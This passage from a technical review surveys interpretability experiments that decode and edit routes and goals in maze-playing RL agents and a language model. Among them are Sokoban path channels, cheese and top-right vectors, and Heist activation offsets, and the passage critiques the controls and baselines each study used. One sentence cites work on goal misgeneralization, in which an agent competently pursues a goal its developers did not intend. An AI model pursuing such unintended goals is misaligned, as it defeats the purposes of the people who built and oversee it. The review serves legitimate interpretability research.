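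Barreto and colleagues fix this by learning a separate ψ for each of several policies and using the highest value among them. Under a policy that heads for C, moving right would have a value of 8. The control agent should therefore have one policy for each goal.

It should also have a feature for each square of the maze. If ψ contains only the goals reached and the number of steps, it is identical for two six-step routes to A, so the experimenter cannot edit the route. A feature for each square makes the two routes differ. An edit then has to change the predictions at every square along the route, or the agent will have the same inconsistent predictions that make the stored successor representation fail the barrier test.

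### Value iteration networks and reactive agents

The value iteration network, which Aviv Tamar and colleagues introduced in 2016, is a more demanding control. Its layers carry out value iteration, a standard method for computing the best move in every state. The network has a reward part R and a transition part P, and it repeatedly updates a map V of values:

V_new(s) = max over a of [R(s,a) + γ Σ P(s′|s,a) V_old(s′)].

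Here P(s′|s,a) is the probability of reaching s′ after move a in s, the sum runs over all possible next squares s′, and γ is the discount. In a maze, value spreads outwards from the goals by one square per iteration.

An experimenter can change R and P independently, but the two mix in V from the first iteration. Suppose a square is four steps from A, which is worth 10, and two steps from B, which is worth 8, and each step of distance multiplies the worth by 0.9. A contributes 6.56 and B contributes 6.48. The square's value is the maximum of the two, 6.56, and the best move is towards A. Raising B's worth to 9 raises its contribution to 7.29, which changes both the value and the best move. V never holds both A's route and B's route at that square. Russek and colleagues point out that this maximum prevents a learner from predicting its future squares first and bringing in the rewards afterwards.

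A sound test should therefore find that R and P can be edited separately, but should not classify V as purely planning or purely valuation. In a grid maze, a trained network of this type can mark walls as large negative rewards in R and use the same transition filters at every square. The part labelled "reward" would then contain much of the information about routes. Setting the parts by hand, with the walls in P and the worth of each goal in R, gives a safer control.

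The negative control is a reactive agent with no planner. A convolutional network with three layers of 3 by 3 filters receives information from only three squares in each direction, so it cannot compute a six-step route. The experimenter could give it an arrow pointing towards the goal with the higher number and train it to walk that way, going round any nearby walls. Reversing the arrow would send the agent to the other goal, but the experimenter should find no route to edit. An agent that adds worth and distance cues into a single sum, as in Henson's objection, is a useful second negative control.

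*Searching for Goals* describes a trained agent that resembles the reactive control. The agent, a transformer with about 5 million parameters, plays Craftax, a two-dimensional survival game inspired by Minecraft. Probes for possible goals did no better on the agent's activations than on the raw observation, and steering the agent along the probes' directions did not make it pursue other goals.

Changing the weights worked much better. The experimenters fine-tuned copies of the agent on new rewards, such as a reward only for killing cows, and then transplanted the weights that had changed most into the original. Transplanting between 500 and 50,000 weights was enough for the original to match the copies. The post interprets this to mean that the agent has reflexes tied to particular goals and no long-range reasoning that someone could redirect toward a new goal. So an experimenter can change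 what an agent pursues even when it probably has no planner.

### An observer model with editable beliefs and desires

*Structured Machine Theory of Mind from Agent Trajectories* (Doering, Malladi and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of editing one labelled part of a network while holding another fixed. The model predicts where simulated pedestrians are going from their movements, but it does not act or plan routes. Each pedestrian chooses among 24 places in six categories, such as places to eat, has stable preferences, and may wrongly believe that some places are closed.

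The model estimates a pedestrian's desires and beliefs from past walks. During training, the simulator supplies the true values of both. The final stage, which predicts the destination, receives only these two estimates and a summary of the current walk. An experimenter can therefore overwrite the estimated desires, leave the other two inputs unchanged, and rerun the final stage.

Doering and colleagues replaced the desires with a hand-made profile for a different category when half the walk was visible. This raised the predicted probability of that category by 0.34 on average. A gentler replacement, averaged from the model's own estimates, had a smaller effect in the same direction.

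Changing beliefs had a much smaller effect. Marking the true destination as closed lowered its predicted probability by about 0.015 for familiar pedestrians and 0.024 for new ones. In the simulator, a pedestrian who believes a place is closed picks another of the same kind, but the predicted probability of such places rose by only about 0.006. More than half of the lost probability went to other categories. When Doering and colleagues averaged each pedestrian's results before testing for significance, the drop was borderline for familiar pedestrians (p = 0.052) and clear for new ones (p = 0.0006).

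A model trained without the belief estimate predicted destinations almost as well, within one percentage point, so the final stage may hardly use the estimate. Editing a part that the network barely uses will leave everything else unchanged, which an experimenter could mistake for selectivity.

The design also guarantees that editing the desires cannot change the beliefs, because the model has already computed both and the final stage takes them as separate inputs. An edit one step earlier, to the summary of past walks, could change both, because the desire estimate draws on that summary and the belief estimate partly does too. In a recurrent agent, an edit at one tick can spread to every channel by the next, so the experimenter has to keep measuring the part that was supposed to stay the same.

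## Finding and changing the route computation

To change an agent's routes, an experimenter first has to decode them from the network's activations. The experimenter then watches a route form from tick to tick, alters it, and checks whether the agent follows the altered version. Any of these steps can give a false positive, so each needs its own control. Researchers have carried out the whole procedure on DRC agents that play Sokoban.

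### Decoding the route

Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square of the board, the direction from which the agent will next step onto it and the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either prediction can also be "never". Suppose a box stands three squares to the left of its target and the agent is about to push it straight there. The push direction is then "right" for the box's square and the next two squares, and "never" for the target. Decoding every square gives the box's route as a chain of arrows from the box to the target.

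Bush and colleagues trained the probes on 3,000 episodes, using what the agent went on to do as the correct answers, and tested them on 1,000 more. Nothing further happens on most squares, so a probe that always answered "never" would usually be right. The researchers therefore used the macro F1 score, which is calculated for each of the five answers separately and then averaged, so that rare answers count as much as common ones.

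Probes trained on the raw board served as the control, and they did far worse than probes trained on the network's activations. Widening the input from one square to a 3 by 3 patch helped the raw-board probes considerably but hardly helped the activation probes. This suggests that the activations at a square already contain most of what can be decoded about that square.

A decoding result can be worthless without this control. *Do Better Goal Representations Improve Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning?* (Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that learn from recorded data to reach any goal they are given in a maze. Probes could predict travel distances almost perfectly from the network's learned representation of the goal, with scores of 0.997 to 0.999. They did just as well from the goal's raw coordinates and from a fixed random transformation of the goal. In a fixed maze,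 the goal's position determines its distance from everywhere else, so a strong enough probe can learn to work out the distances from the position alone.

### When chance is the wrong baseline

Sakib and colleagues also looked for routing in a version of their agent that received each goal as a list of its distances from 256 landmarks. An agent could use such a list to find the shortest distance from its position *s* to the goal *g*:

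distance(*s*, *g*) = min over landmarks *a* of [distance(*a*, *s*) + distance(*a*, *g*)].

For example, one landmark might lie halfway along the shortest route, 5 steps from the agent and 5 from the goal. Another might lie 2 steps beyond the goal, 12 steps from the agent. Going through the halfway landmark takes 10 steps in total, and going through the other takes 14, so an agent that plans this way should use the halfway landmark, even though the other one is closer to the goal.

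The agent read the list through attention, which gives some inputs more weight than others depending on the situation. The researchers measured these weights for 4,096 pairs of positions and goals in two separately trained agents. The correct landmark received 1.59 times the weight expected by chance in one agent and 1.43 times in the other, which looks like evidence of routing.

However, the landmark nearest the goal received 2.52 and 1.85 times the weight expected by chance. Identifying that landmark doesn't require knowing where the agent is, so attention to it isn't evidence that the agent planned a route. The correct landmark is presumably often close to the goal, so an agent that attends to the area around the goal would give the correct landmark extra weight too.

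The route through the landmark with the most weight averaged 9.0 cells in one agent and 11.8 in the other, compared with 5.4 through the best landmark and 11.3 through a random one. Sakib and colleagues conclude that the agents attend to the region of the goal and do not compute shortest paths through the landmarks. To show that an agent computes routes, its results have to beat a baseline that uses the goal's position but not the agent's, because beating chance is too easy.

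### Watching the route form

If a network builds its routes step by step, the decoded route should improve as the network runs more ticks. Bush and colleagues made their agent stand still for the first five steps of each of 1,000 episodes, which gave it 15 extra ticks, and applied the probes after each tick. The probes' macro F1 score rose over the 15 ticks.

In individual levels, the arrows spread forward from boxes and backward from targets, often along several routes at once. In one case, the network first represented a short, blocked route and then replaced it with a longer one. In another, it switched the target it was going to push a box to.

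A rising score means only that the decoded arrows match the agent's later behaviour more closely. The score would also rise if the network represented all the candidate routes from the first tick and gradually settled on one. It therefore helps to measure the length of the chain attached to each box, and to test whether the extra time is what the agent needs.

Taufeeque and colleagues did both in their 2024 study. Their agent sometimes walked in a circle without touching a box, even though it lost points for every step. The decoded routes grew by 2.03 squares per step during these circles, compared with 1.37 squares at the same point in other episodes. This is weak evidence by itself, because the agent tended to circle when its decoded routes were poor, and poor routes have more room to improve.

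In a more convincing experiment, the researchers held the agent still just as it was about to start a circle, for as many steps as the circle would have taken. In at least 60 per cent of levels, its moves for at least the next 30 steps were the same as they would have been after walking the circle. Holding it still for six steps at the start of a level also removed about three quarters of the early circles. The agent therefore seems to benefit from the extra computation and not from the walking.

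### How path channels build a route

Taufeeque and colleagues later explained much of how the routes grow. They inspected all 96 channels of the network's hidden state, the part of its memory that each layer passes on, and found that many channels, which they call path channels, each represent movement in a single direction. A high value at a square in a "box right" channel means that the agent will push a box on that square to the right. An experimenter can read a route from the path channels without training a probe.

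Of the 96 channels, 59 are path channels: 20 for boxes, 10 for the agent and 29 that combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps and others later moves. This division lets the network represent two boxes that will cross the same square in different directions at different times.

Suppose a box is in column 1 of an open row and its target is in column 6. The network builds the route in stages:

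1. The encoder, which processes the picture of the board, starts a segment at each end. Its filters raise the "box right" channel near the box and on the near side of the target.
2. Extension kernels lengthen both segments. These are small filters that pass activation from one square to the next. The forward kernel extends the box's segment to the right, and the backward kernel extends the target's segment to the left, until the two meet.
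3. Where the route has to bend, other kernels pass activation from one direction's channel to another's, for example from "box right" to "box down". Their weights are smaller than those of the straight kernels, so the network tends to continue straight on where it can.
4. Negative contributions stop the segments at walls and at the ends of the route. Without them, the extension kernels would push the route past the target.

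The same kernels remove bad routes. When a segment runs into a wall, the activation there becomes negative, and the kernels carry the negative value back along the segment, weakening the route square by square until another branch can grow. Winner-takes-all connections between the channels then help leave a single route for a box's next moves.

The researchers tested this account by stopping the network from removing bad routes. In one large level, the segment growing back from the target took a wrong branch and hit a wall. Normally the network abandoned that branch and found the correct route. When the researchers made the negative values at the wall positive, the network tried to connect the route through the wall.

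Repeating the edit in 512 levels, at moments when a route was collapsing, kept the neighbouring part of the route active in 85.1 per cent of cases for the channels that represent later moves and 48.9 per cent for those that represent the next few moves. Negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as helping one route suppress another, which may explain the lower figure.

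To check whether one network had arrived at this design by accident, the researchers trained four more from different random starting weights and found path channels and extension kernels in all of them. Whether other kinds of network learn the same method is an open question.

### Altering the route

Changing a route with a probe uses the probe's own weights. Bush and colleagues took the weights *w* for the answer they wanted and added them to the activations *g* at a square:

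*g*_new = *g* + *w*.

Adding the weights for "never" makes the network represent the square as one the agent will not use. Adding the weights for "down" makes it represent either a move onto the square from that direction or a push in that direction, depending on the probe.

The researchers designed levels with a short route and a long one, which the agent could use to walk to the boxes in half the levels and to push one box to a target in the other half. Without edits, the agent took the short route. At every step, the researchers wrote "never" on squares of the short route. They also wrote the direction of the long route at its start until the agent had set off along it. An edit counted as a success only if the agent then solved the level by the long route.

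Any large enough disturbance might push the agent off the short route, so Bush and colleagues repeated the edits with weights from untrained, random probes, scaled to about the same size. The table gives the success rates in per cent, averaged over five probes of each kind.

| Layer edited | Agent's route, trained probes | Agent's route, random probes | Box's route, trained probes | Box's route, random probes |
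|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6 | 33.7 | 56.2 | 31.5 |
| 2 | 90.1 | 29.8 | 72.7 | 30.9 |
| 3 | 98.8 | 27.8 | 80.6 | 4.1 |

The trained probes did better in every comparison, but the random probes sometimes succeeded too. For the agent's route in layer 3, the random probes had a mean success rate of 27.8%, with a standard deviation of 37.9 points. With only five probes, at least one must have succeeded in more than half of the levels. A single random probe would therefore be a poor control, and a high success rate without any control would mean little. The clearest result is for the box's route in layer 3, where random edits almost never worked.

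The 200 levels of each type were rotations and reflections of only 25 handmade designs. The 2024 study by Taufeeque and colleagues used a harder test, which sampled about 24,000 datapoints from difficult standard levels and checked whether an edit changed the next move as intended.

They also used a more careful edit that raised the probe's score for a chosen direction to a fixed target, with the smallest possible change to the activations, and set the scores for the other answers to zero. With a target of 30, a square that scores 5 gets a boost of 25, and a square that already scores 35 gets none. The target needs tuning because a low one may have no effect and a high one can make the agent move at random.

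Edits with the box probe worked in 49.3 per cent of cases, and edits with the agent probe in only 7.1 per cent. Yet the agent probe predicted fairly well, with an F1 score of 72.3 per cent compared with 86.4 per cent for the box probe. How well a probe predicted was therefore a poor guide to whether edits with it would work.

The researchers noticed that the agent often would not push a box where it would get stuck, so they also counted a case as a success if an edit worked for any of the three alternative directions. This raised the success rates to 82.5 per cent for the box probe and 20.7 per cent for the agent probe. But allowing three attempts would raise the rates anyway. If the attempts were independent and each succeeded at the original rate, at least one would work in about 87 and 20 per cent of cases respectively, so the increase does not by itself show that the agent was avoiding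 places where boxes get stuck.

AI systems that do research also have more trouble finding a usable edit than a good probe. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a group of AI agents the question and trained network from Bush and colleagues' study, which Chung co-authored. The agents, working in a research environment called Station, recovered an average of 8.33 of the study's 11 findings and recovered the probing results more readily than the causal ones.

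### Path channels compared with probes

Taufeeque and colleagues later edited the path channels directly and compared the results with those from the probes. They tested 10,000 moves and counted an edit as successful if it made the agent take any of the alternative moves.

| What the edit changed | Box movement | Agent movement |
|---|---|---|
| Path channels | 86.3% | 53.2% |
| Activations, using a probe | 82.5% | 20.7% |

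For boxes, the difference between editing the channels and editing with a probe was small, and the margins of error overlap. Editing the channels worked much better for the agent's own movements. The researchers think this is because a probe also gives weight to channels that merely correlate with the route, so part of each edit changes the wrong channels. Edits to the agent channels still failed almost half the time, partly because these channels affect the next move only when the agent is not pushing a box, and the test also included moves when it was.

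An edit to a path channel must also target the right square. Many of the channels are shifted by a square or two relative to the board, so the researchers estimated each channel's shift before interpreting the channel. An experimenter who skipped this step could edit the wrong square and conclude that the channel has no effect.

Ablation tests whether the network needs the path channels. The network solved 57.6 per cent fewer medium-difficulty levels when the information these channels carried over from the previous step was erased, and 10.5 per cent fewer when the other 37 channels were erased in the same way.

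Part of this gap might arise because there are more path channels than non-path channels. But when the researchers ablated a random 37 path channels, the solve rate still fell by 41.3 per cent, about four times as much as when they ablated the 37 non-path channels. The solve rate therefore depends heavily on the network's memory of its routes. However, a valuation stage that used those routes would also lose its input, so ablation cannot show that the damage was confined to planning.

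### Checking that the agent follows the new route

An edit can change the agent's next move without changing its route. Eight channels in the Sokoban network carry only the next move. Four mark it at the agent's square, and editing them changed the move in 98.9 per cent of cases. The other four spread it across the whole board, and editing them changed the move in 99.7 per cent of cases. Both rates are higher than for any edit to the path channels. Measuring only the next move would therefore suggest that the planner is in these eight channels, although they come after it.

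After the edit, the experimenter should decode the route again and check squares that the edit did not touch. If the edit changed the route, the decoded arrows further along should change too, and the agent should follow them. Bush and colleagues show examples in which a complete new route appeared within four steps. They counted an edit as successful only if the agent finished the level by the long route.

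The edit may also have to stay in place. In the 2024 study, when the researchers stopped forcing the agent onto a worse route, it usually found a better one and followed it. A working planner would do this, since the board still shows the better route. The researchers suggest another possible explanation, that editing only one square left contradictory information on the others. Repeating the edit over the whole route, then removing it at different points along the way, would help distinguish these explanations.

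Overwriting a route changes the planner's output but not how it plans. To change that, researchers have to change the weights that build the routes. Taufeeque and colleagues changed these weights and tested the network on zigzag levels much larger than those used in training. The original network failed above 15 by 15 squares because activation faded as a route grew longer. Multiplying the weights that update and maintain the hidden state by 1.2 let it solve zigzags of up to 25 by 25. Larger increases could make the network unstable and leave it stuck on a bad route.

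### What happened to goal choice

None of these experiments measured whether the agent's choice of goal stayed the same when its route changed. The specially designed levels gave the agent little choice of goal. In levels with two walking routes, both routes led to the same boxes and targets. In levels with two routes for pushing a box, the other three boxes already stood next to targets. An agent that finished such a level by the long route had not rejected another goal, because it had to fill every target anyway.

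The standard levels allowed more choice, but the researchers scored only the next move. Pushing a box left instead of up could send it to a different target, and the edit would still count as a success. Bush and colleagues saw the network switch a box's target even without an edit, so the success rates may include cases in which both the route and the target changed.

The 2024 study also did not find a good separate measure of the target. Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict the next target the agent would fill, but its F1 score was only 54.3 per cent. Edits made with the probe worked in 4.6 per cent of cases, or 13.2 per cent on the more generous measure.

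The long routes also had a higher cost than the short ones, so a change of target could have been a correct response to that cost rather than a side effect. In some levels with two equally good plans, the researchers used edits to keep the agent on one of them, which is closer to the equal-cost test. They did not report whether the agent still valued a competing goal as much as before.

An experimenter could measure this by recording where each box ends up with and without the edit, and repeating the comparison with random edits of the same size. The comparison needs random edits because small changes, such as moving the agent one square or slightly reshaping an obstacle, sometimes change the network's plan for no apparent reason. The two-goal maze gives a simpler measure. At the junction with three exits, an edit that changes only the route should switch the agent between the two exits that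 lead to A, without making it more likely to take the exit to B.

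## Finding and changing which goal the agent pursues

A goal edit should do the reverse of a route edit. At the junction with three exits, it should send the agent to B instead of A, and the agent should then walk to B as efficiently as if it had preferred B all along. The procedure has four steps:

1. Record the network's activations in pairs of mazes that differ only in the goal, and find the activations that change. They should stay roughly the same when the walls move and the goal does not.
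2. Change those activations, either by overwriting them or by copying them from another run.
3. Count how often the agent reaches each goal, and how often it reaches neither.
4. Measure navigation separately, for example by comparing the steps the agent takes to the goal it reaches with the fewest steps possible.

The last step is needed because an edit can change the counts by breaking the agent. Suppose an unedited agent reaches A in 90 runs out of 100 and B in the other 10. After an edit, it reaches A in 30 runs, B in 35 and neither in 35. Visits to A have fallen by two thirds, but more than half of the lost runs now reach neither A nor B. If the runs to B also take 20 steps when 8 would be enough, the edit has probably damaged the planner.

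Even if an edit makes the agent switch cleanly from goal A to goal B, it may not have changed valuation. It may have changed where the network represents a goal as being. Planning and valuation both use that location, so such an edit does not show that they are separable. The edit may also have overwritten the result of valuation. To test valuation, the experimenter needs an edit that changes the value the network assigns to a goal, or how it compares goals, without changing where it represents the goals as being.

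### Cheese and the top-right corner

Most work on goal edits starts from the cheese maze. Mini and colleagues took their agent from a set of 15 that Lauro Langosco and colleagues had trained to study goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues a goal that its developers did not intend.

They first looked for patterns in the agent's behaviour, using 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and to the top-right corner diverge. Always predicting that the agent would reach the cheese was right 71.4 per cent of the time. A prediction from three distances was right 82.4 per cent of the time:

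- the straight line from the cheese to the corner;
- the number of steps from the decision square to the cheese;
- the straight line from the decision square to the cheese.

The agent was less likely to go for the cheese as any of these grew. Leaving out the cheese's distance from the corner reduced the accuracy to 75.9 per cent, while leaving out either of the others reduced it by less than one point. In a blog post about the same work, Mini and colleagues describe one maze where the agent made a four-square detour for cheese near the corner, and another where it would not go two squares out of its way for cheese further from the corner. The agent's choice therefore depends heavily on how similar the cheese's position is to its position in training, as well as on the length of the walk.

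Across 200 mazes, replacing the activations of the eleven cheese-tracking channels with those from a maze where the cheese was elsewhere changed the most likely move at the decision square in 40 per cent of cases. When the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, the move changed in 11 per cent of cases. The channels therefore carry mostly, but not only, the cheese's position.

The effect looks much smaller when averaged over every square of the maze, because most squares lie in corridors where only one move makes sense. Copying the channels from a random maze changed the move probabilities by 1.26 per cent on average, and copying them from a maze with the cheese in the same place changed them by 0.88 per cent. For eleven randomly chosen channels, the figures were 0.54 and 0.60 per cent.

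The agent's response also depended on where the copied channels placed the cheese. The agent went to the copied position when it was near the top-right corner, but when it was at the bottom right, the agent usually ignored it and went to the top-right corner, much as it often ignores real cheese far from that corner. This is consistent with the channels supplying the cheese's position and a later computation determining whether the agent pursues it. In the terms used earlier, the experimenters changed the input to valuation (its operand) and may have left the valuation computation itself (its operator) unchanged.

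A commenter on the blog post made a similar point, asking why channel 55 should count as part of the agent's motivation rather than its belief about where the cheese is. One reply was that a motivation has to consist of simple operations like this one, and that changing the agent's belief about the cheese's location also changes what it seeks. That may be a reasonable use of the word "motivation", but a test of separability has to distinguish motivation from belief, because changing the believed location also changes the planner's input.

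### How far one activation can move the agent

The edit that wrote a single high value into channel 55 used a value of +5.5, which Mini and colleagues had tuned by hand in one maze. To measure its effect, they removed the cheese, targeted each open square in turn, and took the geometric mean of the probabilities of the moves along the path from the start to that square:

score = (π₁ × π₂ × … × πₜ)^(1/t),

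where t is the number of steps and each π is the probability that the agent makes the correct move at that step. In 13 by 13 mazes, the average score was 0.647 when they edited channel 55 alone and 0.695 when they edited all eleven channels.

These scores mix the agent's ability to follow a corridor with its choice of goal, so they are not success rates. On a long path, the choice of goal has little effect on the score. Suppose a path has 20 steps and one junction. If the agent makes the correct move with probability 0.99 at every other step, but turns towards the target only 1 per cent of the time at the junction, the score is still 0.79. The probability of turning towards the target at the junction would be a better measure of goal choice.

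Placing real cheese on the target square was better at drawing the agent there than editing the eleven channels, so the network must also detect cheese in ways that those channels do not capture. The edits became less effective the farther the target was from the path to the top-right corner. One of the researchers guessed in the comments that retargeting would succeed about 50 per cent of the time for the top-left corner of a large maze and 14 per cent for the bottom right, but nobody had measured those rates.

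### Subtracting the cheese

The researchers also changed every activation in the layer at once. They ran the network on a maze with cheese and on the same maze without it, with the agent at the start both times. They called the difference between the two sets of activations the cheese vector and subtracted it from the activations at every square the agent visited.

In a test on 100 mazes, the subtraction made the agent much less likely to turn towards the cheese at the decision square. The agent still navigated, usually towards the top right. Mini and colleagues report that adding random numbers of similar size instead made its behaviour partly incoherent, so disturbing the network does not by itself explain why the agent turned towards the cheese less often.

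The cheese vector seems mostly to represent the presence of cheese at a particular place, rather than how much the cheese is worth. A vector from one maze worked in another only if the cheese was within about two squares of its original position. In several mazes, subtracting the vector made the agent behave exactly as it did when there was no cheese. Adding the vector had no effect, which this account would explain, since the network already represents the cheese as being there. If the vector represented the cheese's value, adding it should make the agent pursue cheese more strongly, and the vector should work wherever the cheese is. The account is incomplete, though, because in a few mazes the agent with the vector subtracted behaved differently from one in a maze without cheese.

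Another commenter suggested using this to find where planning begins. Subtracting the cheese from the input picture would hide it, and subtraction should also work in any layer that is still decoding the picture. The first layer where it stops working may be where the network has started to work out its moves. The experiment would be easy to run, but the subtraction might also fail in a later layer just because the vector in that layer depends on the agent's position.

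Mini and colleagues also built a top-right vector. They altered the walls of a maze so that the agent could reach a square higher up in the corner, and took the difference in activations between the altered and original mazes. Adding this vector drew the agent further into the corner, but subtracting it did not keep the agent away. The researchers suspect that the vector raises the corner's priority. However, because the mazes have different walls, it may also carry the information that a path is open. If that information draws the agent to the corner, the vector has changed the agent's routes and may not have changed how much it values the corner.

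When the experimenters added the top-right vector and subtracted the cheese vector at the same time, the agent ignored the cheese and went to the corner. This is encouraging for experiments that combine edits, but both edits changed goals, so the result is little evidence about planning. These mazes also could not have tested routes separately, because they contain no loops. Exactly one path connects any two squares, so the agent cannot change its route without changing its destination.

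### Four goals in the same channels

The next step, taken in a 2026 master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, was to study an agent with several goals. The agent plays Heist, a maze game from the same collection as the cheese maze. It has to collect up to three keys, always in the order blue, green, red, and use them to open the locks blocking its way to a gem. Its network has five convolutional layers instead of 15, and it mastered the game after about 800 million training steps.

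The author placed each key and the gem in turn at the end of the same corridor and recorded the activations as the Heist agent approached. The same channels responded to every item, so picking out channels by eye would not have worked for this agent. Their average activations rose and fell together, with a mean correlation of 0.96 in one layer and 0.93 in another, but at a different level for each item. The agent seems to use shared channels for its goals and distinguish the goals by how active those channels are, whereas the cheese agent has channels that track its one goal.

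To test goal choice, the author built a cross-shaped maze with one item in each of its four arms and no locks, so the agent could go straight to any item. It took the blue key first in 93 per cent of runs. This preference plausibly comes from training, in which the blue key always came first. The agent was therefore not picking the most efficient target, and it may choose a goal without comparing routes.

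The author then added the same number to every activation in a layer. In a late layer, an offset of +4.8 sent the agent to the green key in 94 per cent of runs, and an offset of -5.8 sent it to the red key in 52 per cent. The agent more often collected nothing at extreme offsets, but it usually still reached something. Remarkably, this crude edit can switch the goal and leave the agent able to walk to it, though walking to the end of an arm in a cross-shaped maze requires little planning.

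An experimenter has to try many offsets to find out what each one does, because the agent's goal does not change in a regular order as the offset increases. In an earlier layer, the red key's best result, 75 per cent, came from a positive offset of just 0.3. The gem was easiest to select from the first layer, where the best offset sent the agent to it in 50 per cent of runs.

### Spatial gating

The thesis proposes an explanation for why a positive offset moves the agent on to the green key. In an ordinary game, some channels have large, strongly negative areas that follow the corridors and mark places the agent still has to visit. When the agent collects a key, the activations around it rise to nearly zero. In one channel, the average rose from -12.6 to -0.8 over an episode.

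The author calls this spatial gating. On this account, raising every activation makes the early game resemble a later stage, when the blue key is gone and the green key is next. The offset would then change how much of the game the network represents as finished, without changing the value it assigns to a green key. The author acknowledges that this does not explain why a large negative offset leads to the red key.

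A more direct test set the activations in some arms of the cross to zero, as if the agent had nothing left to do there. The walls didn't change, so the agent could still walk anywhere. In every test, it went to the arm whose activations had been left alone. When the author shuffled the items between the arms, the agent still avoided the zeroed arms, whatever they contained. Clamping 13 of the 32 channels was enough to produce this effect every time, and leaving out one of the 13 could reduce the success rate by as much as 25 per cent.

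The clamping results are stronger evidence than the offsets because zero is within the normal range for these channels, whereas the offsets push the network into states that do not occur in ordinary play. The author could not be sure the offsets act through the mechanism the network normally uses to select a target. A third kind of edit, which wrote a high value at one location in one channel, mostly needed values above the 99.9th percentile of normal activations. The main results come from one saved version of one network. The gating pattern appeared in other versions from the same training run, but the details of individual channels changed.

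### Lower worth or a closed road

Clamping an arm to zero could work by lowering the value the agent assigns to whatever is there. In that case, the edit changed valuation and the agent still reached another item, which supports separability. Clamping could equally work by removing every route into the arm. The edit would then have changed the planner's output, and the agent would have chosen another item because it no longer had a route to the blue key. If so, the thesis does not show a way to change valuation without changing the routes.

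The cross-shaped maze cannot distinguish these readings, because each arm contains one item and has one way in. The shuffling experiment shows that the effect depends on the place, not the item. That result would fit blocked routes, but it would also fit a network that stores worth as a map, with a value for each place.

A maze with more connections would help. In the first test below, two equally long corridors lead to A, and the experimenter clamps part of one corridor. In the second, A is in an alcove at the side of a room, and the agent has to cross the room to reach B.

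| Area set to zero | If clamping lowers worth | If clamping closes routes |
|---|---|---|
| Part of one corridor to A | Agent chooses A as often as before and uses both corridors | Agent chooses A as often as before but uses the other corridor |
| The room with A in its alcove | Agent crosses the room to reach B | Agent avoids B as well as A |

The network might also combine the two kinds of information in one map, like the map V in a value iteration network. The negative areas in the Heist agent reflect routes, because they follow the corridors, and goals, because they disappear when the agent has collected the item. If worth spreads along the corridors from each item, clamping part of a corridor would stop it from spreading past that point, and the agent would behave as though the road were closed. The last column of the table would then be correct even though the network had no separate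 planner. To rule this out, the experimenter would have to decode the route to A and check whether it stays the same when A's worth changes.

### An agent with goals in its weights

Attempts to repeat this success in other agents have had mixed results. Probes failed in the Craftax agent studied in *Can we change the goals of a toy RL agent*. In hindsight, this is because the agent's surroundings and inventory often make the best next action obvious, so a probe can predict the current goal from the observation even if the network never represents a goal as such.

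Transplanting weights worked better. The experimenters measured the average return (total reward under the new scheme) over 1,000 episodes. A high return shows that the agent can still reach cows after a transplant makes it hunt them, but not that it still finds coal or water as well as before. A transplant that replaced the whole planner with a cow-hunting routine could get the same score.

The transplanted weights might form a circuit that evaluates actions by how well they serve a goal, or they might only strengthen a reflex tied to one goal, so that the agent attacks whenever a cow is near. The authors favour the reflex explanation but describe the evidence as inconclusive. Placing a lake between the agent and the cow would be a useful test, because an agent with only a reflex would walk up to the water and get stuck, while an agent with a planner would go round.

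The method also falls short of retargeting in Wentworth's sense. Each new goal needed its own fine-tuned copy, and most of the goals were things the original agent already did on the way to other achievements. The experimenters did not find a single set of weights into which they could write any goal.

### Readable but hard to steer

Language models can fail in a different way, in which their activations reveal the goal but do not control the behaviour. In the grid task, Arghal and colleagues trained a small nonlinear probe that identified the contents of 75.7 per cent of squares in 11 by 11 grids, compared with 39.1 per cent for a linear probe. Even in the largest grids, the nonlinear probe's top predictions for the positions of the agent and the goal were on average less than two squares from the true positions.

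The decoded maps explained some of the model's mistakes. Of the moves that were wrong in the real grid, an average of 57.9 per cent would have been right in the decoded grid. Overall, however, the model's moves fit the real grid slightly better. Averaged over the grid sizes, about 87 per cent of moves were optimal in the real grid and 82.5 per cent in the decoded grid.

The researchers also trained decoders to predict the next ten moves at once. Before the model had written out its reasoning, the best decoder got the first five moves exactly right in 7.3 per cent of cases. Random guessing among four directions would succeed in 0.1 per cent, but chance is again too easy a baseline. If a decoder could extract only the fact that the goal lay somewhere down and to the right, guessing between those two directions at each step would get all five moves right in about 3 per cent of cases, assuming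 both directions were equally common. The model's activations may contain a plan, but most of the apparent advantage over chance could come from information about the goal's direction.

Arghal and colleagues ran patching experiments on pairs of 7 by 7 grids that differed in the position of the agent or the goal. They chose pairs with no optimal move in common, so that a successful patch had to change the model's move. They copied activations at one of three layers and at one of four places in the text, including the squares that differed. The model's move did not change in any of the 456 runs. Copying all the layers at once always changed it. In 144 control runs, where both grids had the same correct move, patching never changed the model's move, so the patches did not simply disrupt the model.

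Replacing the activations in every layer succeeds, but it doesn't isolate a goal. Doing this for the whole grid comes close to giving the model a different grid as input. Doing it just before the answer also copies the final layer, which determines the move. The researchers conclude that patching a single layer fails because the relevant information is spread over many layers, so the unpatched layers outweigh the patched one. Another possible reason is that the model writes down its reasoning, so it can retrieve the goal's coordinates from the text if they are already there.

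In one of their behavioural tests, the grid had two equally short paths to the goal, one of which passed a useless key, and the model picked up the key in 67.3 per cent of runs. The key merely resembled a goal, yet it seems to have affected the route. This is a risk for goal edits in general, because an experimenter who swaps the objects in a maze to change their worth could change the routes in the same way.

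The four studies provide different amounts of evidence about routes. None decoded the routes before and after changing the goal, and the available checks on navigation are mostly indirect.

| Agent | What the experimenters changed | What they measured | Check that routes stayed intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheese maze agent | Eleven channels, one activation, or a whole layer through the cheese and top-right vectors | Move at the decision square; probability of the path to a target | Indirect: the agent still navigated, but each goal had only one path |
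| Heist agent | Every activation in a layer by a fixed offset; regions set to zero | First item collected | Indirect: the agent usually still reached an item in a simple cross-shaped maze |
| Craftax agent | Activations along probe directions; 500 to 50,000 weights | Pursuit of other goals; average return under each new reward | None beyond success at the new goal |
| GPT-OSS-20B | Activations at one layer or at all layers | Next move | None: the control tested whether the next move stayed the same |

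## Looking for a step that scores and compares routes

The goal edits moved agents from one target to another, but none of them revealed a network scoring its targets. To count as valuation, a quantity inside the network should meet these conditions:

- Each candidate goal or route has its own score.
- The scores exist before the agent has settled on a candidate.
- Changing one candidate's score changes the choice in the direction the new score predicts.

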